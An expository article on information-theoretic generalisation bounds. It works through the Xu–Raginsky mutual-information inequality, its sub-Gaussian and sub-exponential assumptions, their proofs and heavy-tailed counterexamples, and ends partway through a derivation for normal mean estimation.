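# Regularity assumptions in information-theoretic generalisation bounds, and how far they can be weakened

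## What does an information-theoretic generalisation bound say, and what does it assume?

A learning algorithm takes a set of training examples and returns a rule for handling new cases. The rule usually does better on the training examples than on fresh ones, and a generalisation bound is an upper limit on this difference. Older bounds depend mostly on how rich the set of available rules is. The best known uses the VC dimension, the largest number of data points that the rules can label in every possible way. An information-theoretic bound applies to one algorithm and one source of data, and its size depends on how much information the returned rule contains about the training examples.

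A learning algorithm may overfit badly if it memorises its training examples, but it cannot overfit them if it ignores them. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, turned this intuition into an inequality that many later papers build on. The inequality assumes that the loss function, which scores the learned rule's mistakes, is sufficiently regular, and much of the research since then has studied how far this assumption can be weakened.

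### The learning setting

Suppose a hospital wants to predict a disease from the level of one marker in the blood. It has 10,000 past records, each giving a patient's marker level and whether the patient had the disease. It considers 1,000 rules, each of which predicts disease if the marker is above a different cut-off level, and adopts the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on these records. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) introduces the subject with a similar example that has two markers.

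In the usual notation, the records Z_1, ..., Z_n are independent draws from a distribution μ that the hospital does not know, and together they form the training set S. Each rule is a hypothesis w, and the 1,000 rules form the hypothesis space. The hypothesis that the algorithm returns is written as a capital W because it is random; a different batch of records could have led to a different cut-off. Some algorithms also add randomness of their own, so the theory describes an algorithm by the conditional distribution of W given S.

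The loss l(w,z) is a non-negative number that scores hypothesis w on example z. For the hospital it is 1 if the rule gets the patient wrong and 0 if it gets the patient right. When the prediction is a number and not a category, a common choice is the squared loss, the square of the distance between prediction and truth. Averaging the loss over a fresh draw Z from μ gives the population risk, and averaging it over the training set gives the empirical risk:

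L_μ(w) = E[l(w,Z)]

L_S(w) = (l(w,Z_1) + ... + l(w,Z_n)) / n

For a cut-off that the hospital fixed before seeing any records, the empirical risk is an unbiased estimate of the population risk. The winning cut-off is different. It won partly because it suits the disease and partly because it happened to suit these 10,000 patients, and luck of that sort does not carry over to the next patient. The generalisation error measures the average size of the effect:

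gen = E[L_μ(W) − L_S(W)]

The expectation is over the training set and any randomness in the algorithm, so the expected population risk is the expected training risk plus gen. Gen is therefore a property of an algorithm and a data source, not of a single run. It can be zero for an algorithm whose training risk underestimates the population risk on some training sets and overestimates it on others. Usage varies, and *Generalization Bounds* (Hellström, Durisi and colleagues, 2023), a monograph on the field, uses the same name for the difference before averaging.

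### How much the output depends on the data

Relative entropy, or KL divergence, compares two distributions P and Q. It is the average, under P, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of an outcome:

D(P||Q) = E_P[log(dP/dQ)]

The relative entropy D(P||Q) is zero if P and Q agree and positive otherwise, but it is not symmetric. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues illustrate this with dice. Let P be a fair die and Q a loaded one that lands only on even numbers, each equally often. Then D(Q||P) is log 2, about 0.69, because each even number is twice as likely with the loaded die. But D(P||Q) is infinite, because the fair die can land on a three, which has probability zero under Q.

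Mutual information applies the same comparison to pairs. Take the pair (S,W) as it really arises: a hospital's records, and the cut-off that it chose from them. Now pair those records with the cut-off that a second hospital chose from its own batch, where both batches come from μ. Records and cut-off each have the same distribution as before, but they are now independent, and the distribution of this mixed pair is the product distribution. The mutual information is the relative entropy between the real pair and the mixed one:

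I(S;W) = D(P_{S,W} || P_S ⊗ P_W)

The mutual information I(S;W) is zero exactly when the output W is independent of the data S. If the algorithm has only k hypotheses to choose from, then I(S;W) ≤ H(W) ≤ log k. Here H(W) is the entropy of the output, the average negative log-probability of the chosen hypothesis, which measures how unpredictable the output is to someone who has not seen the data.

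### Sub-Gaussian losses

The loss function determines how far a given amount of dependence on the data can shift the average loss. If the loss is occasionally very large, even a weak dependence can shift the average a long way, provided it affects those rare cases.

To exclude this, Xu and Raginsky impose a condition on the cumulant generating function, or CGF. For a random variable X this is log E exp(t(X − EX)), as a function of t. The exponential gives great weight to large deviations from the mean, so the CGF stays small only if such deviations are rare. X is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ if

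log E exp(t(X − EX)) ≤ t²σ²/2 for every real t.

The right-hand side is the CGF of a normal variable with standard deviation σ, so the tails of X must be no heavier than those of a normal curve. For example, the probability that X lies more than 4σ from its mean is at most 2e^(−8), or about 1 in 1,500. Any variable confined to an interval [a,b] is sub-Gaussian with parameter (b−a)/2, whatever its distribution. The hospital's loss lies between 0 and 1, so σ = 1/2 is valid for every cut-off.

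### The theorem and its origin

Suppose that l(w,Z) is sub-Gaussian under μ with the same parameter σ for every hypothesis w. Then, as Xu and Raginsky proved,

|gen| ≤ √(2σ² I(S;W) / n).

The bound depends on I(S;W)/n, the information that the output carries about the training data, divided by the number of examples. If I(S;W) stays the same as n grows, four times as many examples halve the bound. The size of the hypothesis space does not appear in the bound, and the space may be infinite.

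The idea came from *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015), which studied an analyst who can compute any of k statistics φ_1, ..., φ_k and chooses which one to report after looking at the data. In one example, a researcher has measurements of 2,000 genes in 1,000 people and reports the gene whose activity correlates best with weight change. When other researchers repeat such a study, the correlation tends to shrink. Let T be the index of the reported statistic. If every φ_i is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, then the reported value differs from its true mean, on average, by at most σ√(2 I(T;φ)), where I(T;φ) is the mutual information between the choice and all the computed values. If the statistics are averages over n independent data points, each with parameter σ, then σ/√n replaces σ.

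If an analyst picks the statistic before seeing the data, then I(T;φ) = 0 and there is no bias. If the analyst instead reports the largest of k independent normal variables with mean zero and standard deviation 1, then I(T;φ) = log k and the inequality limits the bias to √(2 log k). For k = 1,000 this limit is 3.72, while the actual bias, the average of the maximum, is about 3.24. The ratio of the two approaches 1 as k grows, so the inequality can't be improved much for this kind of selection.

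Russo and Zou's data-analysis result applies to learning if we let φ_i be the empirical risk of the i-th hypothesis, so that the choice T is the output W. Their result covers finitely many hypotheses. Xu and Raginsky extended it to infinite hypothesis spaces and replaced the information about the list of empirical risks with the information about the training set, which is never smaller but can be much easier to calculate. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out that Olivier Catoni had published a related bound for bounded losses about a decade before Xu and Raginsky, but it received less notice.

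### A case with numbers

The hospital has k = 1,000 cut-offs and n = 10,000 records. The information is at most log 1,000, about 6.91, and σ² is 1/4, so

|gen| ≤ √(2 × 0.25 × 6.91 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0186.

If the adopted cut-off misclassifies 10% of the training records on average, it will misclassify at most 11.9% of new patients on average. A grid of a million cut-offs would raise the limit on the gap between these two averages to just 2.63 percentage points, because multiplying k by a thousand only doubles log k.

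These figures concern a signed average, in which errors in opposite directions can cancel. Xu and Raginsky also bounded the average absolute difference between population and empirical risk, with log 2 added to the information term. For the hospital this gives 0.0195, only slightly more than the bound on the signed average.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the deviation of averages, shows without any information theory that, with probability 95%, all 1,000 empirical risks lie within 0.023 of their population risks at once. The information-theoretic bound is useful when I(S;W) is well below log k. Suppose that the marker separates the sick from the healthy so cleanly that the hospital always chooses one of the same ten neighbouring cut-offs, whatever records it has. The information is then at most log 10, about 2.30, and the information-theoretic limit drops to 0.0107. All 1,000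 rules remain available, so a bound that depends only on the number of rules would not change.

The true value of gen may still be far below the bound. Suppose an algorithm estimates the mean of a normal distribution by the sample average, with squared distance as its loss. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, calculated that gen is exactly 2vd/n, where d is the number of dimensions and v the variance in each. With v = 1, d = 1 and 10,000 examples, that is 0.0002. They also derived a tighter bound from the information that W carries about each example individually. But Wu, Manton and colleagues (2023) note in *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* that even this bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n in this problem, while gen shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The 2017 theorem gives no bound for this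 simple, well-behaved algorithm, because the problem violates the theorem's assumptions.

### Where the theorem needs regularity

One requirement limits the tails of the loss when the hypothesis w is fixed and only the example varies. In mean estimation, the loss (w − Z)² is the square of a normal variable, so its tails decay more slowly than those of a normal distribution. Its CGF is infinite for t ≥ 1/(2v), so no σ satisfies the condition, whatever the value of w.

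The theorem also requires a single σ to hold for every hypothesis, including those the algorithm would almost never return. Suppose x and y are normal variables and a line with slope w has absolute loss |y − wx|. The loss is sub-Gaussian for each slope, but its sub-Gaussian parameter grows roughly in proportion to |w| when the slope is steep, so no single σ works for every line. Mean estimation has this problem as well as heavier tails, because the variance of the loss grows without limit as w moves away from the true mean, as Bu and colleagues observe.

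The expectations must also exist, and a loss that is sub-Gaussian for every fixed hypothesis does not guarantee this. Bu and colleagues give the example l(w,z) = w + z with a standard normal Z. For every fixed w this loss is sub-Gaussian with parameter 1. But if W has a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, the loss of an independent pair W' and Z' has no mean either.

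Finally, the inequality gives a useful bound only if the information term is finite. This term is infinite for the sample mean of continuous data, because the mean is a deterministic function of the training set and has a continuous distribution.

Researchers still commonly start from the 2017 condition that the loss is sub-Gaussian for every hypothesis. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026), which analyses data augmentation, assumes it, and *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses it to cover losses that are not confined to the range 0 to 1.

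Many common losses, however, are unbounded. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) lists the squared, absolute and cross-entropy losses among the standard examples. Cross-entropy, or log loss, grows without limit as the probability a classifier assigns to the right answer approaches zero. Rewards, the payoffs a learning agent collects, can have even heavier tails. If a reward has a lognormal distribution, all its moments are finite, but its CGF is infinite for every positive t, so the theorem does not cover it for any σ.

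## Why does the proof ask for sub-Gaussian losses?

If the hypothesis and data are independent, the training risk equals the population risk on average. So gen is the difference between the average training risk under the product distribution and under the joint distribution. The proof of the 2017 theorem bounds this difference using the mutual information, which is the relative entropy between the two distributions. This step requires a condition on the tails of the loss.

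### The Donsker–Varadhan formula

The conversion rests on a formula due to the mathematicians Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan. Let P and Q be two distributions with D(P||Q) finite, and let g be any function for which E_Q[e^g] is finite. Then

E_P[g] ≤ D(P||Q) + log E_Q[e^g].

The left-hand side is an average under P, which may be a complicated distribution. The right-hand side involves only the relative entropy between P and Q and an exponential average under Q, which is often easy to calculate.

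The proof takes one line of algebra. Multiply the probability of each outcome under Q by e^g, then divide by E_Q[e^g] so that the total is 1 again. This gives a new distribution Q_g, and writing out the logarithms shows that

D(P||Q) − E_P[g] + log E_Q[e^g] = D(P||Q_g).

The formula follows because relative entropy is never negative. The two sides are equal exactly when P = Q_g, that is, when g is log(dP/dQ) up to a constant. D(P||Q) is therefore the largest value that E_P[g] − log E_Q[e^g] can take, which is how most papers state the formula.

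For example, let Q be a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ², and let P have the same variance but mean m. Their relative entropy is m²/(2σ²). With g(x) = tx the formula becomes

tm ≤ m²/(2σ²) + t²σ²/2.

At t = m/σ², both sides equal m²/σ², so the shift in the mean is exactly σ√(2D(P||Q)). This has the same form as the generalisation bound.

### From the formula to the bound

Take P to be the joint distribution of S and W and Q to be their product distribution, so that D(P||Q) is I(S;W). For g take t(L_μ(w) − L_s(w)), where t is any real number. Under the joint distribution the average of g is t·gen, so

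t·gen ≤ I(S;W) + log E exp(t(L_μ(W') − L_S(W'))),

where W' has the same distribution as W but is independent of S. This choice of g follows Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues; Xu and Raginsky use the empirical risk alone. Subtracting it from the population risk means that the proof does not have to control how L_μ(w) varies from one hypothesis to another.

The next step is to limit the exponential average. Fix a hypothesis w. The difference L_μ(w) − L_S(w) is the average of the n terms L_μ(w) − l(w,Z_i), and because the examples are independent, the exponential of their sum has an expectation that splits into a product. Hence

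log E exp(t(L_μ(w) − L_S(w))) = Σ_i log E exp((t/n)(L_μ(w) − l(w,Z_i))) ≤ n · (t/n)²σ²/2 = t²σ²/(2n).

The equality uses independence, and the inequality is the sub-Gaussian condition with −t/n in place of t. This divides the exponent in each factor's bound by n², and the n exponents add up, so σ² becomes σ²/n.

The limit t²σ²/(2n) is the same for every w, so it survives averaging over W'. This is the point at which the proof needs a single σ for all hypotheses. Putting the pieces together gives, for every real t,

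(σ²/(2n))t² − gen·t + I(S;W) ≥ 0.

As a function of t, the left-hand side is a parabola that opens upwards and never falls below zero. It therefore has at most one real root, and its discriminant can't be positive:

gen² − 4 · (σ²/(2n)) · I(S;W) ≤ 0.

Rearranging gives |gen| ≤ √(2σ²I(S;W)/n), which completes the proof.

The condition must hold for every real t, but an upper limit on gen uses only one value. For positive t, dividing by t gives gen ≤ I(S;W)/t + tσ²/(2n), and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2n·I(S;W))/σ, where its two terms are equal. For the hospital with 1,000 cut-offs and 10,000 records, the best t is about 743. Each term is then 0.0093, which gives the earlier total of 0.0186. Each patient's loss is multiplied by t/n, or 0.074, in the exponent. The result would be the same for a loss whose CGF met the condition up to 0.074 and was infinite further out.

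### Other limits on the CGF

Nothing in the argument depends on the limit being a parabola. Write λ for t/n, and suppose that for every hypothesis w

log E exp(λ(L_μ(w) − l(w,Z))) ≤ ψ(λ) for 0 ≤ λ < b,

where ψ is a convex function with ψ(0) = ψ'(0) = 0. The same steps now give λ·gen − ψ(λ) ≤ I(S;W)/n for every λ in that range. The largest value of λx − ψ(λ) over λ is the Legendre dual of ψ at x, written ψ*(x). So ψ*(gen) ≤ I(S;W)/n, and inverting the dual gives

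gen ≤ ψ*⁻¹(I(S;W)/n) = inf over 0 < λ < b of (I(S;W)/n + ψ(λ))/λ.

Bu and colleagues proved their bound based on individual examples in this general form. They used one function for positive λ and another for negative λ because the loss may have different tails above and below its mean. Jiao, Han and Weissman (2016) had already derived the corresponding rule in *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* for Russo and Zou's analyst, who chooses which statistic to report after seeing the data.

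With ψ(λ) = σ²λ²/2 the dual is x²/(2σ²), its inverse is σ√(2y), and the rule returns the 2017 theorem. A slightly larger ψ covers the sub-gamma variables, whose tails are no heavier than those of a gamma distribution. For these, ψ(λ) = σ²λ²/(2(1 − cλ)) for λ < 1/c, and the bound becomes

σ√(2I(S;W)/n) + c·I(S;W)/n.

Chi-squared variables, which are sums of squared standard normals, belong to this class. With p terms in the sum, σ² = 2p and c = 2 are valid for the upper tail.

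The inverse dual also appears in the Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that an average strays far from its mean. As Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues point out, the population risk of a hypothesis fixed in advance exceeds its empirical risk by more than ψ*⁻¹(log(1/β)/n) with probability at most β. Setting β = e^(−I) makes this threshold equal to the information-theoretic bound. For example, if an algorithm's output carries log 1,000 nats of information about its training data, the bound on its average gap is the same as the gap that a fixed hypothesis exceeds with probability at most 1/1,000.

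### Sub-exponential losses

A loss is sub-exponential with parameters σ and b if its CGF is at most σ²λ²/2 whenever |λ| < 1/b. The parabola is the same as before, but it ends at 1/b. Write y for I(S;W)/n. The rule asks for the smallest value of

y/λ + σ²λ/2 for 0 < λ < 1/b.

Without the restriction, the best choice would be λ = √(2y)/σ. This lies inside the interval if y is less than σ²/(2b²), and the sub-Gaussian bound then holds unchanged. If y is larger, the expression decreases all the way to the end of the interval, and its value there, by + σ²/(2b), is the bound. The result is

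|gen| ≤ σ√(2I(S;W)/n) if I(S;W)/n ≤ σ²/(2b²),

|gen| ≤ b·I(S;W)/n + σ²/(2b) otherwise.

The two formulas join smoothly at the threshold, where both equal σ²/b and have slope b in I(S;W)/n. In the second regime, σ²/(2b) is less than b·I(S;W)/n, so 2b·I(S;W)/n is also a valid upper bound, and a simpler one.

Published versions of these constants disagree. Russo and Zou give bI + σ²/(2b) for their problem, which matches the linear formula. Jiao and colleagues add the square-root regime, but print the threshold as σ²/(2b) and the constant term as σ²/(2b²). Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues have the right threshold but the same constant term as Jiao and colleagues. Both σ and b are in units of loss and information has no units, so the threshold must contain σ²/b² and the constant term σ²/b. When b > 1, the printed constant term σ²/(2b²) is smaller than the derivation supports.

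Suppose an algorithm uses past data to choose among 1,000 forecasts. Each forecast has a normal error with standard deviation 1, and the loss is the squared error. This loss is a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom, for which Russo and Zou give σ = 2 and b = 4. The threshold is then 1/8 per example, while the total information is at most log 1,000, or 6.91. With 100 examples, the information per example is at most 0.069, and the limit on |gen| is 0.74, the same as for a sub-Gaussian loss with σ = 2. With 20 examples, the information can reach 0.345 per example, which is above the threshold, and the limit is 1.88, whereas the sub-Gaussian formula would give 1.66. The two limits are equal from 56 examples on.

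Russo and Zou also use the linear regime to bound squared errors. The square of a sub-Gaussian variable is sub-exponential, so a bound on averages of sub-exponential variables applies. If every statistic is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, the one the analyst reports has mean squared error at most σ²(1.25 + 10·I(T;φ)).

### Why an exponential moment is needed

The step from a parabolic CGF to a square-root bound also works in reverse. The Donsker–Varadhan formula has a dual, the Gibbs variational principle, in which P varies and g stays fixed:

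log E_Q[e^g] = sup over P of (E_P[g] − D(P||Q)).

Suppose that |E_P[X] − E_Q[X]| ≤ σ√(2D(P||Q)) for every distribution P. By the Donsker–Varadhan formula, the cumulant generating function (CGF) of X − E_Q[X] under Q, evaluated at t, is the supremum over P of t(E_P[X] − E_Q[X]) − D(P||Q). If P has relative entropy D, this expression is at most |t|σ√(2D) − D, whose maximum is t²σ²/2, reached at D = t²σ²/2. The CGF is therefore at most t²σ²/2 for every t, which means that X is σ-sub-Gaussian under Q. Since sub-Gaussianity also implies the square-root bound for every P, the two conditions are equivalent.

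Particular algorithms can do better than the bound, because relative entropy measures how much one distribution differs from another, whether or not the difference affects the loss. Russo and Zou describe an analyst who uses the value of φ_1 only as a random number to choose which of the other statistics to report. The choice contains a lot of information about the data, but if φ_1 is independent of the other statistics, the reported value has no bias, however heavy its tails. A bound that depends only on the amount of information must also cover the worst case, in which all of the dependence makes extreme values more frequent.

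When X has no exponential moment, meaning that E_Q[e^(λX)] is infinite for every λ > 0, the worst case has no limit of any form. Choose a large x, and let q be the probability under Q that X exceeds x. Conditioning on this event multiplies the density there by 1/q, so the conditional distribution has relative entropy log(1/q) from Q. Now let P be a mixture that draws from the conditional distribution with a small probability p and from Q otherwise. Relative entropy is convex, so D(P||Q) ≤ p·log(1/q), while the mean rises by at least p(x − E_Q[X]). To keep the relative entropy below a fixed ε, set p = ε/log(1/q). The mean then rises by at least

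ε(x − E_Q[X]) / log(1/q).

Suppose the loss X exceeds a large value x with probability q. A change of distribution with a small KL divergence ε can raise that probability to about ε/log(1/q), which raises the mean loss by at least roughly εx/log(1/q). If q shrinks like e^(−cx), this quantity stays near ε/c however large x is. If X has no exponential moment, some values of x make log(1/q)/x as small as we like, so the same ε can raise the mean by an unlimited amount.

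A Pareto variable with index 3 and minimum 1 exceeds x with probability x^(−3). Its mean is 1.5 and its variance is 0.75. With ε = 0.01 and x = 1,000,000, the mixture draws from the far tail with probability 0.00024, which raises the mean to about 363. With x = 1,000,000,000, the mean rises to about 241,000, and the relative entropy is still at most 0.01. For a normal variable with variance 1, the same relative entropy could move the mean by at most about 0.14.

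The same problem arises in risk analysis. In *Measuring Distribution Model Risk*, Breuer and Csiszár (2013) measure the danger of relying on a wrong financial model by the worst expected value of the result X over all models within a given relative entropy of the preferred one. If that limit on relative entropy is small and the problem is regular, the worst model is the preferred one reweighted by e^(θX), as in the distribution Q_g above. If X has no exponential moment on the relevant side, the total weight is infinite and the reweighted model does not exist.

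Kruse, Schneider and Schweizer (2015) show in *What's in a ball?* that even the smallest relative-entropy ball around a lognormal distribution, a power law or a Weibull distribution with heavier than exponential tails contains models with an infinite mean. Reducing the radius does not help, because if some distribution with a heavier tail lies at a finite relative entropy, another with essentially the same tail behaviour lies arbitrarily close. The exponential distribution is the boundary case. An alternative with finite entropy is at a finite relative entropy from it essentially whenever the alternative has a finite mean. Around a lognormal distribution, the squared logarithm of the variable only needs to have a finite mean under the alternative, and many distributions with infinite means satisfy this condition.

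### Picking the largest of k

A small learning problem shows the same effect with mutual information. The single training example (n = 1) consists of k independent numbers z_1, ..., z_k from the same distribution, and hypothesis j has loss −z_j. The algorithm minimises its training loss, so it picks the hypothesis with the largest z_j. All hypotheses have the same population risk, so gen is the expected maximum of the k numbers minus their common mean. By symmetry, the algorithm picks each hypothesis with probability 1/k, and the training example determines its choice, so I(S;W) = log k.

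The table gives gen for three distributions, next to the sub-Gaussian bound for σ = 1. The exponential distribution has mean 1, and the Pareto distribution has index 3 and minimum 1.

| k | Information (log k) | Sub-Gaussian bound, σ = 1 | gen, standard normal | gen, exponential | gen, Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 2.15 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 1.45 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 3.72 | 3.24 | 6.49 | 12.0 |
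| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 5.26 | 4.86 | 13.4 | 134 |

The normal column is Russo and Zou's example again, with gen just below √(2 log k). In the exponential column, gen grows in proportion to log k, as the linear regime of the sub-exponential bound allows. The Pareto column starts with the smallest gap of the three and ends with by far the largest. The maximum of k Pareto variables, divided by k^(1/3), has a limiting distribution with mean Γ(2/3), or about 1.354, where Γ is the gamma function. At k = 1,000,000 this gives a gap of 1.354 × 100 − 1.5, or about 134. Since k is e^I, the gap grows like e^(I/3), exponentially in the information. Jiao and colleagues apply the same limit from extreme value theory to general power-law tails with index β > 1, for which the constant is Γ(1 − 1/β).

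So no bound of the form σ√(2I) with a fixed σ holds for the Pareto loss. The loss has a standard deviation of 0.87, but σ would have to be about 25 for the bound to hold in the last row of the table, and about 210 at k = 1,000,000,000.

More data helps less with heavy tails than with light ones. Suppose each of k hypotheses has n independent Pareto values and the algorithm picks the hypothesis with the highest average. A large average usually comes from a single huge value, and as long as this holds, the gap is roughly 1.354(k/n²)^(1/3). With a million hypotheses and 1,000 examples, the gap is about 1.35. Normal variables with the same variance would give a gap of at most 0.14.

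A small change to the algorithm shows that no function of the mutual information alone can bound the gap for these losses. The changed algorithm picks the largest z_j with probability p and otherwise chooses a hypothesis at random. Its mutual information is at most p·log k, and its gap is p times the gap in the table. If p = 0.01/log k, the mutual information never exceeds 0.01, but the gap grows like k^(1/3)/log k and is about 327 for k = 10^18.

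These examples do not rule out several other kinds of bound. If the hypothesis space is finite, a bound may depend directly on k. Jiao and colleagues note that the expected maximum of k variables is at most k^(1/β) times (E|X|^β)^(1/β), if this moment is finite. They also replace mutual information with measures of dependence that give more weight to large density ratios, and a finite moment is then enough for a bound. They conclude that mutual information is not fundamental to this kind of bias.

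The direction of the tail also matters. The loss −z_j has a heavy lower tail, so chance can make a hypothesis's training risk far lower than its population risk. A non-negative loss has no such tail. With the non-negative loss z_j, an algorithm that picked the hypothesis with the largest training loss would have a gap of the same size but opposite sign, because its training risk would be far higher than its population risk. For non-negative losses, the example therefore rules out a bound on |gen| but not an upper bound on gen.

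## Which part of the loss must be well behaved, and for which hypotheses?

A loss can be sub-Gaussian in two senses. The uniform condition requires l(w,Z) to be sub-Gaussian with the same parameter σ for every fixed hypothesis w, so only the example Z varies. The averaged condition lets the hypothesis vary too, and requires l(W',Z') to be sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, where W' and Z' are drawn independently from the distributions of the output and of an example. Xu and Raginsky state their theorem under the uniform condition. Bu and colleagues prove their individual-example bound under either condition.

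Chen, Shui and Marchand (2021), in *Generalization Bounds For Meta-Learning*, compare the two conditions in an appendix. Both hold for any bounded loss, with the same σ, but neither implies the other for unbounded losses.

### Two counterexamples

The earlier example of the loss w + z, with standard normal data and a Cauchy output, meets the uniform condition but not the averaged one. The two conditions can differ even without heavy tails. If the algorithm instead returns 10 or −10 with equal probability, the variance of l(W',Z') is 101. The averaged condition then requires σ to be at least √101 ≈ 10.05, because a sub-Gaussian variable's variance is at most σ².

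For the opposite case, let Z be 1 or −1 with equal probability, let the loss be wz, and suppose the output has a standard normal distribution. Then W'Z' is also standard normal, so the averaged condition holds with σ = 1. For a fixed w, however, the loss is w or −w, with standard deviation |w|, which is unbounded, so no single σ works for every hypothesis.

Bu and colleagues use the squared loss on normal data to make the same point. Chen and colleagues object that this loss does not quite fit, because under the product distribution it is a multiple of a chi-squared variable, whose CGF has a quadratic bound only for negative t. That is enough to bound gen from above but not to bound |gen|. They also conclude that the averaged condition is the stronger of the two for unbounded losses, which the coin example contradicts.

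### A gap in the 2017 proof

Xu and Raginsky first prove that if a function f(S',W') is σ-sub-Gaussian under the product distribution, then its averages under the joint and product distributions differ by at most σ√(2I(S;W)). They apply this lemma to the empirical risk, f(s,w) = L_s(w). The uniform condition makes L_S(w) sub-Gaussian with parameter σ/√n for each fixed w, and from this they infer that L_S(W') has the same property when W' is random and independent of S.

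This does not follow. If l(w,z) = w + z and the output is 10 or −10, the empirical risk of W' is W' plus the average of the examples. The standard deviation of this risk is above 10 for every n, but if the inference held, it would be at most 1/√n.

The theorem is still correct. Subtracting L_μ(w) from the empirical risk, as in the earlier proof, repairs the step. The difference has mean zero for every hypothesis, so the bound on the CGF still holds after averaging over W'.

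Chen and colleagues notice the faulty step and suggest that a rigorous version should assume the averaged condition instead. But that condition alone does not give the factor 1/√n. For example, the loss l(w,z) = w with a standard normal output satisfies it with σ = 1, but the average of n such losses is still W', which has the same spread as a single loss.

### Using one example at a time

The averaged condition does suffice if the proof handles the examples separately. By linearity,

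gen = (1/n) Σ_i (E[l(W',Z')] − E[l(W,Z_i)]).

Each term involves only the output and one example. Applying the Donsker–Varadhan formula to each pair gives the bound of Bu and colleagues,

|gen| ≤ (1/n) Σ_i √(2σ² I(W;Z_i)).

Because the examples are independent, the terms I(W;Z_i) sum to at most I(S;W). The square root is concave, so the bound that uses these terms is at most √(2σ²I(S;W)/n). The 2017 inequality therefore also holds under the averaged condition.

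The individual terms I(W;Z_i) can be much smaller than the mutual information between W and the whole training set. Suppose the examples are n ≥ 2 fair coin flips and the algorithm returns 1 if the number of heads is odd and 0 if it is even. The output carries log 2 nats about the training set, but it is independent of each flip, so every I(W;Z_i) is zero and gen is zero for any loss.

*Tighter Expected Generalization Error Bounds via Convexity of Information Measures* (2022) also uses the averaged condition. It averages the n joint distributions of W and Z_i, then measures the relative entropy between this average and the product distribution. Since relative entropy is convex, the result is at most the average of the I(W;Z_i). The two are equal for an algorithm that ignores the order of its examples, because all n joint distributions are then the same.

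Both conditions imply a third, which requires l(W',Z') − L_μ(W') to be sub-Gaussian under the product distribution. The uniform condition implies it with the same σ. The averaged condition implies it with parameter at most 2σ, because L_μ(W') is the mean of the loss given W' and is therefore also sub-Gaussian with parameter σ. The individual-sample bound holds under this third condition because subtracting L_μ(w) from the loss leaves gen unchanged.

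### Only the interaction needs a tail condition

The same cancellation works for other terms. Write the loss as

l(w,z) = a(w) + b(z) + c(w,z).

If the loss splits as l(w, z) = a(w) + b(z) + c(w, z), and a(W) and b(Z) have finite means, then these means cancel in gen, because the output W and each example Z each have the same distribution under the joint and product distributions. So gen for l equals gen for c, and only the interaction term c needs a tail condition. The functions a and b may depend on the unknown distribution μ, because they appear in the proof and not in the algorithm.

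Suppose an insurer predicts the size of a claim by a single number w between 0 and 10, with loss |w − z|. Claims have a Pareto distribution with index 1.5 and minimum 1, so their mean is 3 and their variance is infinite. The loss then has infinite variance for every w, and no σ satisfies the uniform or the averaged condition. The term |5 − z| does not depend on w, and subtracting it from the loss leaves a difference that always lies between −5 and 5, so σ = 5 is valid. If the insurer chooses among 1,000 possible values of w using 10,000 past claims, then |gen| is at most 5√(2 × 6.91/10,000), or about 0.186.

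In general, suppose the loss is Lipschitz in w with constant K, and every hypothesis lies within distance R of some w0. Then l(w,z) − l(w0,z) lies between −KR and KR for all w and z. This bound is stronger than either condition requires. The tails of the data do not matter, provided that l(w0,Z) has a finite mean.

However, the Lipschitz constant must not depend on the example. When a line with slope w predicts y from x, the difference |y − wx| − |y| is at most |w||x| in size, so extreme values of x can make it large but extreme noise in y cannot. Subtracting a function of z alone does not help at all when an algorithm picks the largest of k Pareto variables, with loss −z_j for hypothesis j. Each hypothesis has its own heavy-tailed variable, and no such function can cancel more than one of them.

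For squared loss, (w − z)² = w² + z² − 2wz, and only −2wz remains. If m is the mean of the data, −2(w − m)(z − m) differs from this only by terms in w alone, terms in z alone and a constant. So for any algorithm whose output and data have finite variance,

gen = (2/n) Σ_i Cov(W,Z_i).

The tail condition also becomes milder. If the data are normal with variance v and all hypotheses lie within R of m, then for each w the interaction is normal with standard deviation at most 2R√v. The interaction is therefore sub-Gaussian, although the squared loss is not.

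### Estimating a normal mean

We can test these ideas exactly on the sample mean of normal data. Let Z be normal in d dimensions with mean m and variance v in each coordinate, let W be the sample mean, and let the loss be the squared distance between w and z. Each coordinate of W has covariance v/n with the same coordinate of Z_i, so gen = 2vd/n by the covariance formula.

The total information I(S;W) is infinite here, but the individual terms are finite. Each coordinate of W has variance v/n, which falls to (n−1)v/n² once Z_i is known, and for normal variables the information is half the logarithm of this ratio:

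I(W;Z_i) = (d/2) log(n/(n−1)).

This is about d/(2n), so the n terms add up to about d/2.

Bu and colleagues apply the individual-sample bound to the whole loss. Under the product distribution, W' − Z' is normal with variance (n+1)v/n in each coordinate, and the loss is that number times a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom. For negative t its CGF is at most d((n+1)v/n)²t². The result is

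gen ≤ vd · ((n+1)/n) · √(2 log(n/(n−1))),

or about vd√(2/n).

This bound is loose because most of the variation in the loss comes from the squared distance between Z' and m, which does not depend on the hypothesis. With d = 1, v = 1 and n = 100, the loss has variance 2.04, but the interaction term has variance only 0.04. The interaction term's variance shrinks like 1/n because W' gets closer to m as the sample grows.

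For the interaction term −2(w − m)·(z − m), the average over Z' for a fixed w gives exp(2t²v‖w − m‖²). The average over W' then gives the CGF

−(d/2) log(1 − 4t²v²/n),

which is finite for |t| < √n/(2v). So the interaction term is not sub-Gaussian either, but the bound needs only one value of t. At t = 1/(2v) the CGF is (d/2) log(n/(n−1)), exactly equal to the information. The bound (I + CGF)/t therefore becomes

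gen ≤ 2vd log(n/(n−1)).

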